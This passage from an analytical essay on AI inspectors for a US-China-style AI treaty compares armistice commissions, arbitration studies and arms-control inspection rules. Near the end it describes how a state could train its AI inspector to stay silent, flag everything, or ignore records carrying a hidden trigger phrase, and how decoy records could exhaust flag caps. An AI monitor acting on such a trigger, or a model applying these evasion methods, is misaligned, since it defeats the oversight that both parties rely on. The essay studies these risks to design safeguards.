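Israel withdrew from the Syrian commission in 1951 and had stopped attending the Egyptian one by 1955. The chairmen could find a party guilty but could not punish it, so a government that expected to lose could leave with little consequence. The Lebanese commission had the same composition as the Egyptian one but worked smoothly. That border was calmer, and Israeli patrols there were more relaxed about people crossing it. The voting rule therefore explains how the commissions reached their findings better than why some collapsed.

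### Two commissions in Vietnam

The Geneva agreement of 1954, which ended France's war in Vietnam, assigned supervision to a commission made up of Canada from the Western side, communist Poland, and non-aligned India, which chaired it. The commission could make most recommendations by majority vote, but it had to be unanimous on violations that might restart the war, such as an army refusing to withdraw as agreed or entering the other side's zone. If members disagreed on such a case, they could send majority and minority reports to the governments that had attended the Geneva conference.

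India often cast the deciding vote. In a 1962 special report, India and Canada found that North Vietnam had sent armed men and weapons to the South, and Poland dissented. The report also found that South Vietnam had broken the agreement by accepting increased US military aid. In 1965 India and Poland reported on American and South Vietnamese air raids against the North, while Canada objected that their account was incomplete. Neither report stopped the violations. India's votes with each side at different times were some evidence of its independence, although it also had its own interests in Asia.

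A similar commission of Canadians, Indians and Poles worked in Cambodia. Time describes how the commission's officials examined the remains of a helicopter attack on the village of Prey Toul, which had killed one civilian and injured 23 people. The magazine considered the fragments clearly American. But when the officials looked at a grenade of the kind that American helicopters fired, the Canadian said for the record that it was "unusually rusty". He may have had good reason to suspect that somebody had planted it, but he also represented an American ally, and a reader of the record could not tell which explained the remark.

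The Paris agreement of 1973 created another commission for Vietnam, this time with two communist members, Hungary and Poland, and two non-communist ones, Canada and Indonesia. All four had to agree on every report. If they disagreed, the commission could forward their separate views, but these did not count as its findings.

This arrangement combined Korea's even split with a formal veto for each member, so the commission could not issue an official finding against one side unless the members friendly to that side agreed. Canada left after about six months because it believed the commission could not do its job, and Iran took its place. The fighting continued until North Vietnam's victory in 1975, which a majority rule would not have prevented.

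### The Soviet troika proposal

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated in Geneva over a ban on nuclear tests. They planned an international organisation, headed by a single neutral administrator, that would run monitoring stations and send inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors. In March 1961 the Soviet delegation proposed replacing the administrator with a council of one Western, one communist and one neutral member, which could act only if all three agreed. The plan became known as the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

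Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Khrushchev had recently fallen out with UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld over the Congo crisis, and wanted three people to run the UN as well. President Kennedy replied at the UN that even the three horses of a troika did not have three drivers.

The United States and Britain rejected the plan for the test ban because the council would have given each side an absolute veto, which the Soviet member could have used to stop an inspection on Soviet territory. The council's neutral member could not have overruled either side.

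Khrushchev's objection to a single administrator did have some basis, however, because whoever held that post would have settled every dispute between the two sides, as Hutchison did between Israel and Jordan. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a biased decision was a worse risk than no decision.

They never resolved this or agreed on how many inspections to allow each year. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside with its own instruments. Underground tests remained legal because the Americans thought telling them apart from earthquakes would require inspections on the ground.

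### How often arbitrators side with the party that named them

Supervisory commissions were few, and each operated in a different political crisis. Investment arbitration provides many more cases. A foreign investor who accuses a government of breaking an investment treaty usually names one arbitrator, and the government names another. The two parties together, the two arbitrators, or an outside institution choose the third, who presides.

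Van den Berg (2015), in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, revisits his survey of about 150 published awards and decisions. An arbitrator named by one of the parties dissented in 34 of them (22%), and in all 34 the losing party had named the dissenter. If the winner's and loser's arbitrators had been equally likely to dissent, the chance of this would have been about one in 17 billion. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, cites a similar count from commercial arbitration, where all 22 dissents with a known author in 2001 favoured the party that had named the dissenter.

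Some of the dissents concerned small sums. In Salini v. Jordan the majority split the tribunal's costs equally, but Jordan's arbitrator thought the investors should pay two thirds of the costs for the final stage. Van den Berg's *Qualified Investment Arbitrators* describes a practice of "mandatory dissent", in which arbitrators believe they must dissent whenever the majority rules against the party that named them.

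More recent data show a weaker pattern. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, found dissents in 14% of the cases they studied, which ran up to 2022 and covered several sets of arbitration rules. In their first dissents, arbitrators named by investors favoured the investor 70% of the time, and those named by governments favoured the government 76% of the time. Peinhardt and Miller suggest that their results may differ from van den Berg's because of the choice of cases or how researchers classify a dissent. Many awards give each side part of what it wanted, so it is not always clear whom a dissent favours.

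Most tribunals in both studies reached a decision without a recorded dissent. Unless the result was a compromise, the losing party's arbitrator had accepted a decision against the party that named them. A hostile inspector, as defined here, would never do that. But the lack of a recorded dissent does not prove agreement, because arbitrators have reasons to seem easy to work with, and a majority may soften an award to avoid a dissent.

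### Selection, loyalty and the appointment experiment

Arbitrators may favour the party that named them because parties choose people who already share their views, or because being chosen makes arbitrators lean towards that party. The counts cannot separate these explanations, so Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, ran survey experiments with arbitration professionals.

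In Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, one of the two researchers describes their experiment, in which 266 participants read about the same invented dispute and said how the parties should divide the arbitration costs. Some participants, chosen at random, learned that one of the parties had appointed them, while the others had a blind appointment and did not know who had chosen them. Those who knew were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay.

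Random assignment rules out that parties had picked sympathetic arbitrators, so the arbitrators' knowledge of who had appointed them probably caused the difference. The experiment tested a decision that leaves arbitrators a lot of discretion, and it could not measure how individual bias affects a whole tribunal.

Equal and opposite biases in the two appointed arbitrators can leave the average result unchanged while giving the president more power. Suppose an unbiased arbitrator would make the government pay in half of all cases, the investor's arbitrator in 70%, and the government's in 30%. If the three vote independently and the president is unbiased, the government still pays in half of the cases. But the two appointed arbitrators disagree in 58% of cases, compared with 50% if both were unbiased, so the president decides more of them. If one side's arbitrator is more biased than the other's,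 the average result changes too.

Blind appointment would remove the bias that comes from arbitrators knowing who appointed them, but parties could still choose arbitrators sympathetic to their side. Florence Jaeger, a reader of the article, also doubted that the appointments would stay secret, because arbitrators could guess who had appointed them once they discussed the facts and the law.

### What a dissent does for an arbitrator's career

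Arbitrators can show by dissenting that they will stand up for a certain kind of client. Peinhardt and Miller followed 472 arbitrators and compared the roles they held before and after their first dissent. The table gives the estimated change in the probability of holding each role.

| Role in a later case | Change after a first dissent |
|---|---|
| Arbitrator named by an investor | +11 points |
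| Arbitrator named by a government | +28 points |
| President of a tribunal | −17 points |
| Investor's lawyer | −10 points |
| Government's lawyer | −8 points |
| Expert | −4 points |

The changes add up to zero because the analysis predicts which role someone will have if they take part in another case. It does not show whether dissenters get more work overall or whether dissent caused the changes. Still, the pattern fits the idea that parties look for committed allies, while presidents need a reputation for working well with both sides.

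Van den Berg therefore describes a somewhat different problem from Peinhardt and Miller. An arbitrator may feel loyal to the party that appointed them in the present case, or may want to impress parties in future ones. Either motive can produce the same dissent. A rule that hides who appointed the arbitrator would not remove the desire to impress future parties if dissents were still public.

### The case for letting each party choose

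Charles Brower, an American arbitrator, is a prominent defender of party appointment. He has ten dissents in Peinhardt and Miller's data, the most of anyone. In *The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale*, he argues that arbitration can survive only if its users see it as legitimate, and that the right to choose arbitrators is important to that legitimacy. In a 2017 survey that Rogers cites, 79% of respondents said that party appointment gives a party greater confidence in the process, while only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions to make good appointments. Confidence matters because no court reviews the substance of an award, and the system relies on losers to comply voluntarily.

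This argument is at least as relevant to an AI agreement between rival states. The United States and China can refuse to sign, and no court could force them to accept a finding. If a government would refuse to join without its own inspector on the panel, a somewhat less accurate inspection might be better than none.

But the survey asked people who use arbitration, and they may value things that outsiders do not. Rogers objects that this defence does little to show whether a tribunal looks legitimate to anyone except the parties. Other countries would also rely on an agreement to limit dangerous AI, and they might care more about whether the panel catches violations than about the two rivals' comfort. The parties' own acceptance can also be brief. In Korea, each side chose two members of the commission, but within three years the UN Command had ended the inspections, partly because it did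 not trust the members the other side had chosen.

A second defence is that a party's own arbitrator can make sure the tribunal understands that party's case. In Rogers's version, the appointed arbitrator acts as a devil's advocate and challenges the others when they agree too easily. She considers most empirical claims about biased arbitrators deeply flawed. She also argues that every judge inevitably has some bias, so a tribunal should use opposing biases to check each other. Van den Berg replies that shared views might explain some dissents but not all 34, and that the threat of a dissent can create distrust within a tribunal. Critics have had some success, and a model investment treaty that the Netherlands adopted in 2019 removes party appointment.

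An AI inspector could also help the others understand its supplier's case. If A's laboratory pauses its training runs for an ordinary technical reason, A's inspector may recognise this while the others mistake the pause for an attempt to avoid the cap. But it can correct them only if the inspectors exchange reasons before they vote. If the system only counts flags, the inspector's understanding affects only its own vote.

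Discussion also gives a tribunal some protection against an obviously partisan member. Experienced arbitrators warn that a tribunal's president soon notices such a member and stops listening. But a fixed agreement rule gives a hostile inspector's vote full weight, however implausible the inspector's reasons are.

### Which of these problems AI inspectors would share

An AI inspector could be more biased toward the party that supplied it than a human appointee would be. Opponents of party appointment worry that parties will choose sympathetic judges. A government that names an arbitrator must choose among people with their own opinions and reputations, but a government that supplies an AI inspector could train it to be sympathetic.

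Researchers could at least repeat Puig and Strezhnev's experiment with the AI inspectors. They could run the same model on the same logs thousands of times, telling it in some runs that it acts for A, in others that it acts for B, and in the rest nothing about who supplied it. This would measure how much being told which side it acts for changes the model's votes. It would not detect a bias from training that affects the votes even when the model isn't told its side.

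A panel of two AI inspectors from each side and no neutral one would deadlock in contested cases, as the Korean commission did, and faster computers would only make it deadlock sooner. A neutral inspector would be in the same position as the UN chairmen. A losing government could call that inspector biased and leave the agreement, as Israel left the commissions.

The career incentives that Peinhardt and Miller studied could apply to the supplier of an AI inspector, though not to the model itself, which does not seek reappointment. A company that sold neutral inspectors under several agreements would want governments to keep choosing its models, and a government would probably object to a model that had flagged it before. If both rivals had to approve the neutral inspector, suppliers might learn to offer one that rarely flagged anyone.

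The commander at Uiju could withhold the log without automatically losing the case, but in an AI inspection under Cankaya's design, A fails the challenge if it withholds a record.

This works only for traffic that the taps recorded. The teams at Manpo found that every train matched North Korea's reports, but if Lee was right, the aircraft came in somewhere else. A could likewise pass every challenge at its declared data centres while training the forbidden model at one that B doesn't know about.

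## Ways to limit vetoes and false accusations

When A and B each supply one hostile inspector, no agreement rule can prevent both a veto and a false accusation, because the rule uses only their votes. The two countries can still limit the harm by changing what a vote triggers, or by requiring evidence to support it.

### A different threshold for each consequence

The parties can set a different consequence for each value of *k*. On a panel of three, one flag could prompt a second look at the record, two could produce a formal report against A, and three could trigger an automatic penalty that neither government can stop, such as a suspension of chip imports. The table shows how often each would happen in 10,000 cases that include 10 violations. Honest inspectors again catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of compliant cases, with independent errors.

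| Panel | Second looks | Reports (false ones) | Automatic penalties (false ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 307 | 13 (3) | 7 (0) |
| A's inspector never flags | 209 | 9 (1) | 0 |
| B's inspector always flags | 10,000 | 209 (199) | 9 (1) |
| Both of these | 10,000 | 109 (100) | 0 |

A's hostile inspector can no longer stop a second look, and B's can no longer cause a penalty by itself. But A's inspector can still block every penalty by never flagging. A government that plans to cheat would supply such an inspector, so the automatic penalty would fall only on governments that supplied honest ones. The parties could fix this by ignoring A's inspector when they decide on a penalty, but if B's inspector always flagged, the neutral inspector would then decide alone.

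B's inspector can also make the second look useless by demanding one for every record. Even with honest inspectors, a second look has to add something new, such as neighbouring records or a stronger model, because the same three inspectors rereading the same file will probably repeat their mistakes.

### Turning a silent veto into a visible deadlock

Cankaya's release rule, which opens an investigation whenever the inspectors disagree, is a small version of this scheme. Under an ordinary unanimity rule, a veto by A's inspector looks the same as compliance, because neither produces a report. The release rule makes the disagreement visible, and A doesn't get a clean result.

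This hurts A only if A needs the clean result. If nothing depends on it, A can tolerate a permanent deadlock, as the governments in Korea did for almost three years. The parties could make chip exports to A conditional on a clean inspection, but B could then cut off those exports by flagging everything. A deadlock that suspends benefits for both countries would discourage both vetoes and false accusations, though it would have less effect on the country that needs the benefits less.

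### Two treaty rules for opening an investigation

Somebody also has to decide whether an investigation goes ahead. Two arms control treaties let a vote among governments settle this, with opposite defaults.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires at least 30 members of its Executive Council to approve an inspection within 96 hours. Under both treaties, neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

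| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop the inspection | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Result if nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Other members needed to get the opposite result, if both disputing states sit on the council | 9 that do not vote to stop it | 20 that do not vote to approve it |
| Evidence the accuser must give | All appropriate information behind its concern | Data from monitoring stations or from its own technical monitoring |

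An abstention therefore helps the accuser under the chemical weapons rule and the accused under the test-ban rule. For opening an inspection, the first is close to an any-flag rule and the second is closer to majority rule, but neither vote decides whether anyone broke the treaty.

Under the test-ban treaty, an accuser faces its hardest vote at the start of an inspection. Once the team has sent its progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the whole council (26 members) votes to end it. Drilling and extensions beyond the first 60 days each need 26 votes in favour. If the inspectors recommend stopping, only a two-thirds majority can overrule them.

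### Whether states have used these rules

No council has voted under either rule. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) says that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. States have instead asked for special missions in countries including Syria, Iraq and Ukraine. They also use the convention's milder procedure, in which the council asks a state to explain a suspicious situation within ten days. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) refers to a joint request of this kind that France submitted in March 2026.

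The test-ban treaty has 179 parties but has not entered into force. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). For now its inspectors can only practise, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reports that Namibia was due to host a field exercise in 2026. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which both deny. An on-site inspection could help settle such a dispute, but nobody can request one until the treaty is in force.

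No government requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in 28 years, which is some evidence that an easy right to inspect won't bring a flood of malicious requests. But this may not hold for AI inspectors. A government that demands a challenge inspection does so openly and harms its diplomatic standing if it is wrong, whereas an AI inspector can raise hundreds of flags, and its supplier can blame any false one on the software.

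A right that nobody has used may also be hard to use. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not designated an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. A joint AI inspection would avoid some of the resulting delays because the machines would already be in A's building, but any human investigators would still have to get in.

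Deciding who approves an investigation is hardest with only two parties. A draft AI treaty article, *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, would require a majority of the treaty's Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a council that would initially consist of the United States and China. A majority of two is both members, so the accused could block any inspection unless it were barred from voting, in which case the accuser would decide alone. The draft article also requires both states to approve the inspectors, which gives each another way to obstruct inspections. It provides for lists of inspectors approved in advance, which would reduce that risk.

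### Flags that other inspectors can check

The parties can provide more evidence for the agreement rule by requiring each flag to identify the stored records that show the violation. The flag can cite the records' hashes, as in Cankaya's design, and the other inspectors then open the same records and check the claim.

If they can settle it by calculation, one correct flag is enough. A's inspector can't veto the finding by staying silent, because anyone can repeat the calculation, and B's inspector can't fabricate one, because the repetition would fail. The proof that no rule works for two parties doesn't apply here, since it covered only rules that use votes alone. But many violations don't leave evidence of this kind:

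| Alleged violation | What the flag can point to | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A changed or deleted a record | A hash with no matching data | Calculation |
| A ran a model that was not on the approved list | The record of one request | Calculation, by re-running the request |
| A exceeded the cap on training runs | Many records from one period | Calculation, once the parties agree on what counts as one run |
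| A used a model for a banned purpose | The text of an answer | Judgement |
| 400 small experiments formed a banned programme | All 400 records | Judgement |
| A trained a model at a hidden data centre | Nothing in the stored records | Evidence from outside the system |

For banned purposes and programmes, the requirement still helps a little, because it prevents B from making a vague accusation and gives everyone the same text to argue about. But the inspectors have to vote on what the text means, so the voting problem returns.

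Suppose that 60% of A's violations can be checked by calculation and B's inspector finds 90% of those. B can then prove 54% of A's violations even if A's inspector is hostile and there is no neutral inspector. Under unanimity, the two inspectors would report none. A would probably respond by switching to violations that calculation can't check, so the parties should write as many rules as possible in terms that it can. "No unapproved model" is easier to enforce than "no dangerous research", although it may prohibit less of what the parties are worried about.

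The requirement can also silence an honest inspector that has good reason for suspicion but can't identify a particular record. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the difficulties of AI verification. B can prove a violation with one record, but A can't prove there were none, however many clean records it produces. The test-ban treaty lets governments support a request with their own technical monitoring, and an AI agreement would probably need something similar for hidden data centres.

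### Making false flags expensive

Cankaya borrows the condition for deterring cheats from a cryptography paper, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. It also applies to fabricated flags, so B's chance of being exposed multiplied by the penalty has to exceed B's gain. If a false flag would delay A's project by a month and B has a 30% chance of being exposed, the penalty has to be worse for B than a delay of about three months to its own projects.

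The chance of exposing a false flag is close to 100% if the flag rests on calculation, so even a small penalty will deter B. If the flag rests on judgement, the chance may be close to zero, because B can always claim that its inspector honestly read the evidence differently, and no realistic penalty would then deter B.

Penalising every wrong flag regardless of motive would punish honest inspectors too. In the example of 10,000 cases, an honest inspector raises about 11 wrong flags for every correct one, because violations are rare. If the penalty for each wrong flag were more than about one eleventh of what B gains from catching a violation, B would do better to stop flagging altogether, and A would have a veto without doing anything.

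Both treaties allow penalties only for abuse. Under the test-ban treaty, the council can make a state that files a frivolous or abusive request pay for the preparations, and can suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the council considers whether the state should pay some of the inspection's costs. A large country might be willing to pay to disrupt a rival, so suspending its rights is probably the stronger deterrent. B could still avoid suspension by asking an ally to make the accusation.

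### How false alarms weaken deterrence

False alarms also affect whether A decides to cheat. Game theorists study this in "inspection games", which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir surveyed in a 2002 handbook chapter. In these models, one player chooses how to inspect, the other chooses whether to break the rules, and a false alarm is costly for both. A compares the penalty it risks by cheating with the penalty it risks anyway. If *D* is the probability that a cheating A is penalised, *F* the probability that a compliant A is penalised, *L* the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating, A complies when

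(*D* − *F*) × *L* > *G*.

The simpler condition that Cankaya uses leaves out *F*. That makes little difference for one record, but a round of inspection covers thousands. Suppose honest inspectors check 3,200 records, a cheating A has misreported 0.1% of its records, and A is penalised if the panel reports at least one violation:

| Rule for a report | Compliant A penalised | Cheating A penalised | Penalty needed to deter A |
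|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | None is large enough |
| Majority | 61% | 98% | 2.7 times the gain |
| Unanimity | 0.3% | 90% | 1.1 times the gain |

Under the any-flag rule, A will be penalised whatever it does, so it has no reason not to cheat. Requiring unanimity catches fewer cheats, but a smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating because an honest party is almost never penalised. This is a good reason to reserve automatic penalties for unanimous findings when the inspectors are honest.

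However, the argument depends heavily on the inspectors' errors being independent. In the simple model of shared failures used earlier, if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, all three inspectors wrongly flag about 0.3% of compliant records. An honest A would then receive about ten unanimous false flags per round and be penalised nearly every time. The parties could raise the trigger, for example to 20 unanimous flags. This would still expose an A that misreported 1% of its records, because it would receive about 34. An A that misreported 0.1% would receive only about 12 and would be hard to distinguish from an honest A.

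Avenhaus and colleagues also show that an inspector can benefit from publicly committing to its procedure before the other side chooses. A then knows what it risks and, in their model, complies. Rivals who write the agreement rule into a treaty make the same kind of commitment, provided they will actually impose the penalty.

### Limits on flags, and tests of the inspectors

A cap on how many flags an inspector can raise per round can keep one that flags everything from overwhelming the second looks. In a round of 3,200 checks, an honest inspector with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 32 false flags, and would exceed 50 only about once in a thousand rounds. A cap of 50 would therefore rarely restrict an honest inspector, but it would limit a hostile one to 50 flags instead of 3,200.

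A could try to use up B's flags by filling its records with harmless oddities as decoys. B's inspector might then find 163 suspicious records, only three of them real violations, and be unable to tell which. If the inspector had to flag records as it read them, A could put the decoys first. If the inspector can read the whole round and then flag 50 of the 163 at random, it has a 67% chance of including at least one real violation.

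Caps on whole inspections can be exploited too. The draft AI treaty article allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country's territory, and under the test-ban treaty no state has to accept two inspections at once. An ally of A could use up the allowance by requesting inspections of harmless sites. Both texts make this difficult by requiring the council's approval, and under the draft article the council can also raise the limit. A cap for each accuser would be harder to exploit than a cap for each country inspected, though B's allies could then add their allowances to B's.

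Test cases with known answers can quickly expose an inspector that never flags anything, a problem that a cap does not address. An honest inspector that misses 10% of violations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing three in a row, if its errors are independent. The OPCW tests laboratories in this way. It sends samples for analysis only to designated laboratories, and updates the list after each round of proficiency tests.

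A's inspector must not know which cases are tests. Invented records will not match any stored hash, so an inspector that sees the hash check fail can recognise them as tests. The neutral party could instead pose as a customer and send requests for banned help to A's AI service over the monitored cables. If A's model complied, the exchange would go into the real records, and the neutral party would know it was there. This could test how inspectors treat banned uses, but not how they treat secret training runs, because a customer can't order one.

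A could also mark the records of its real violations with a harmless-looking phrase and train its inspector to ignore any record containing that phrase. The inspector would then flag the tests but not the real violations. Software that rephrased each record before the inspectors read it might remove the mark, but it could also remove evidence or add errors.

### Secrets that a flag can force into the open

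The main drawback of these remedies for an honest A is disclosure. In a second look or an investigation, somebody examines A's records more closely, and B's inspector influences which ones. If B wants to learn about a certain training method, its inspector can flag the files that describe it. With a cap of 50 flags per round and one round a month, B could choose 600 of A's records a year for closer examination.

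*Verification for International AI Governance* calls the general problem the "transparency-security tradeoff" and describes it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A state may become less secure by being open enough to prove its compliance.

Both older treaties let the inspected state protect information unrelated to the agreement. Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors should also begin with the least intrusive method that might work, and the inspected state has 48 hours to identify material in the draft report that it thinks should not circulate. Cankaya likewise wants the parties to agree beforehand on escalating levels of disclosure. In a joint AI inspection, the levels might be:

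1. The clusters repeat the check on fresh machines, and nobody sees the record.
2. A supplies related records, and the inspectors examine them inside the evaluation environment.
3. Investigators from a neutral country read the record there and report only their conclusion.
4. A and B's experts examine the relevant part together.

If, for illustration, each of the first three levels settled nine tenths of the cases that reached it, the neutral investigators would read 6 of B's 600 chosen records a year, and B's experts would probably see none or one. Disputes about a project's purpose would be more likely than calculation errors to reach the later levels, and they often concern the most secret work.

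Random selection would also make it harder for B to target a particular record. If neutral investigators read 5 of the 50 flagged records each month, chosen by lot, B would have a 10% chance of getting any particular one read. If three of the 50 were real violations, the investigators would have a 28% chance of reading at least one each month and a 98% chance over a year, as long as A kept cheating at the same rate. This method works for violations that continue for months, but not for one that could do its damage in a week.

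A can abuse these protections as well, by claiming that every flagged record contains unrelated secrets. The test-ban treaty forbids a state from using its right to confidentiality to hide a violation, but nobody can enforce this without knowing what the state is hiding. Both treaties require the inspectors' final report to describe how much access they received, so any restriction is at least on record. Refusing access is still weak evidence of guilt if an honest country with valuable secrets would refuse too.

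### Telling a fault from cheating

Even after an investigation, A and B may agree that something went wrong but disagree about why. Cankaya warns that if A knows it can dismiss any anomaly as a malfunction, the system will no longer deter A. But Cankaya also warns that governments can make disastrous mistakes when they act on ambiguous technical evidence, citing the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

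Repeating a calculation on fresh machines can rule out some explanations. If the mismatch disappears, the fault was in the inspection equipment, although B could have caused it on purpose. If it remains, A's original record is wrong. A software bug should produce the same error in other records made with the same version. An isolated wrong record could be a lie or a one-off hardware error, and repeating the calculation can't show which.

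The number of mismatches is more informative. If one calculation in 100,000 goes wrong by accident, an honest A has about a 3% chance of at least one mismatch in 3,200 checks, but only a 0.05% chance of two or more. The parties could agree to forgive one mismatch per round and treat a second as cheating unless investigators found a common cause.

A could exploit this allowance. If it misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, but only an 83% chance of finding the two now needed. B would need about 5,000 checks to get back to 96%. That is a modest amount of extra work for avoiding most false accusations, at least where the checks are calculations.

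The parties could also avoid the question of motive by holding A responsible for the result. Cankaya's design already does this when A can't produce the data behind a hash, since A fails the challenge whether it deleted the data deliberately or lost it in a fire. The parties could extend this to any unexplained mismatch above the agreed rate, with a penalty mild enough for an honest country to accept occasionally. A would then have a reason to maintain its machines and records well. A cheating government might also accept a mild penalty, so the penalty would have to rise with each failure.

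None of this helps much with judgements. If A's inspector cleared the 400 experiments and B's flagged them, the parties would have no known error rate to consult and no calculation to repeat. Both treaties leave the final decision to governments. Each treaty's executive council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. A disagreement among three AI models could therefore end in a vote among states, some of them allies of A or B.
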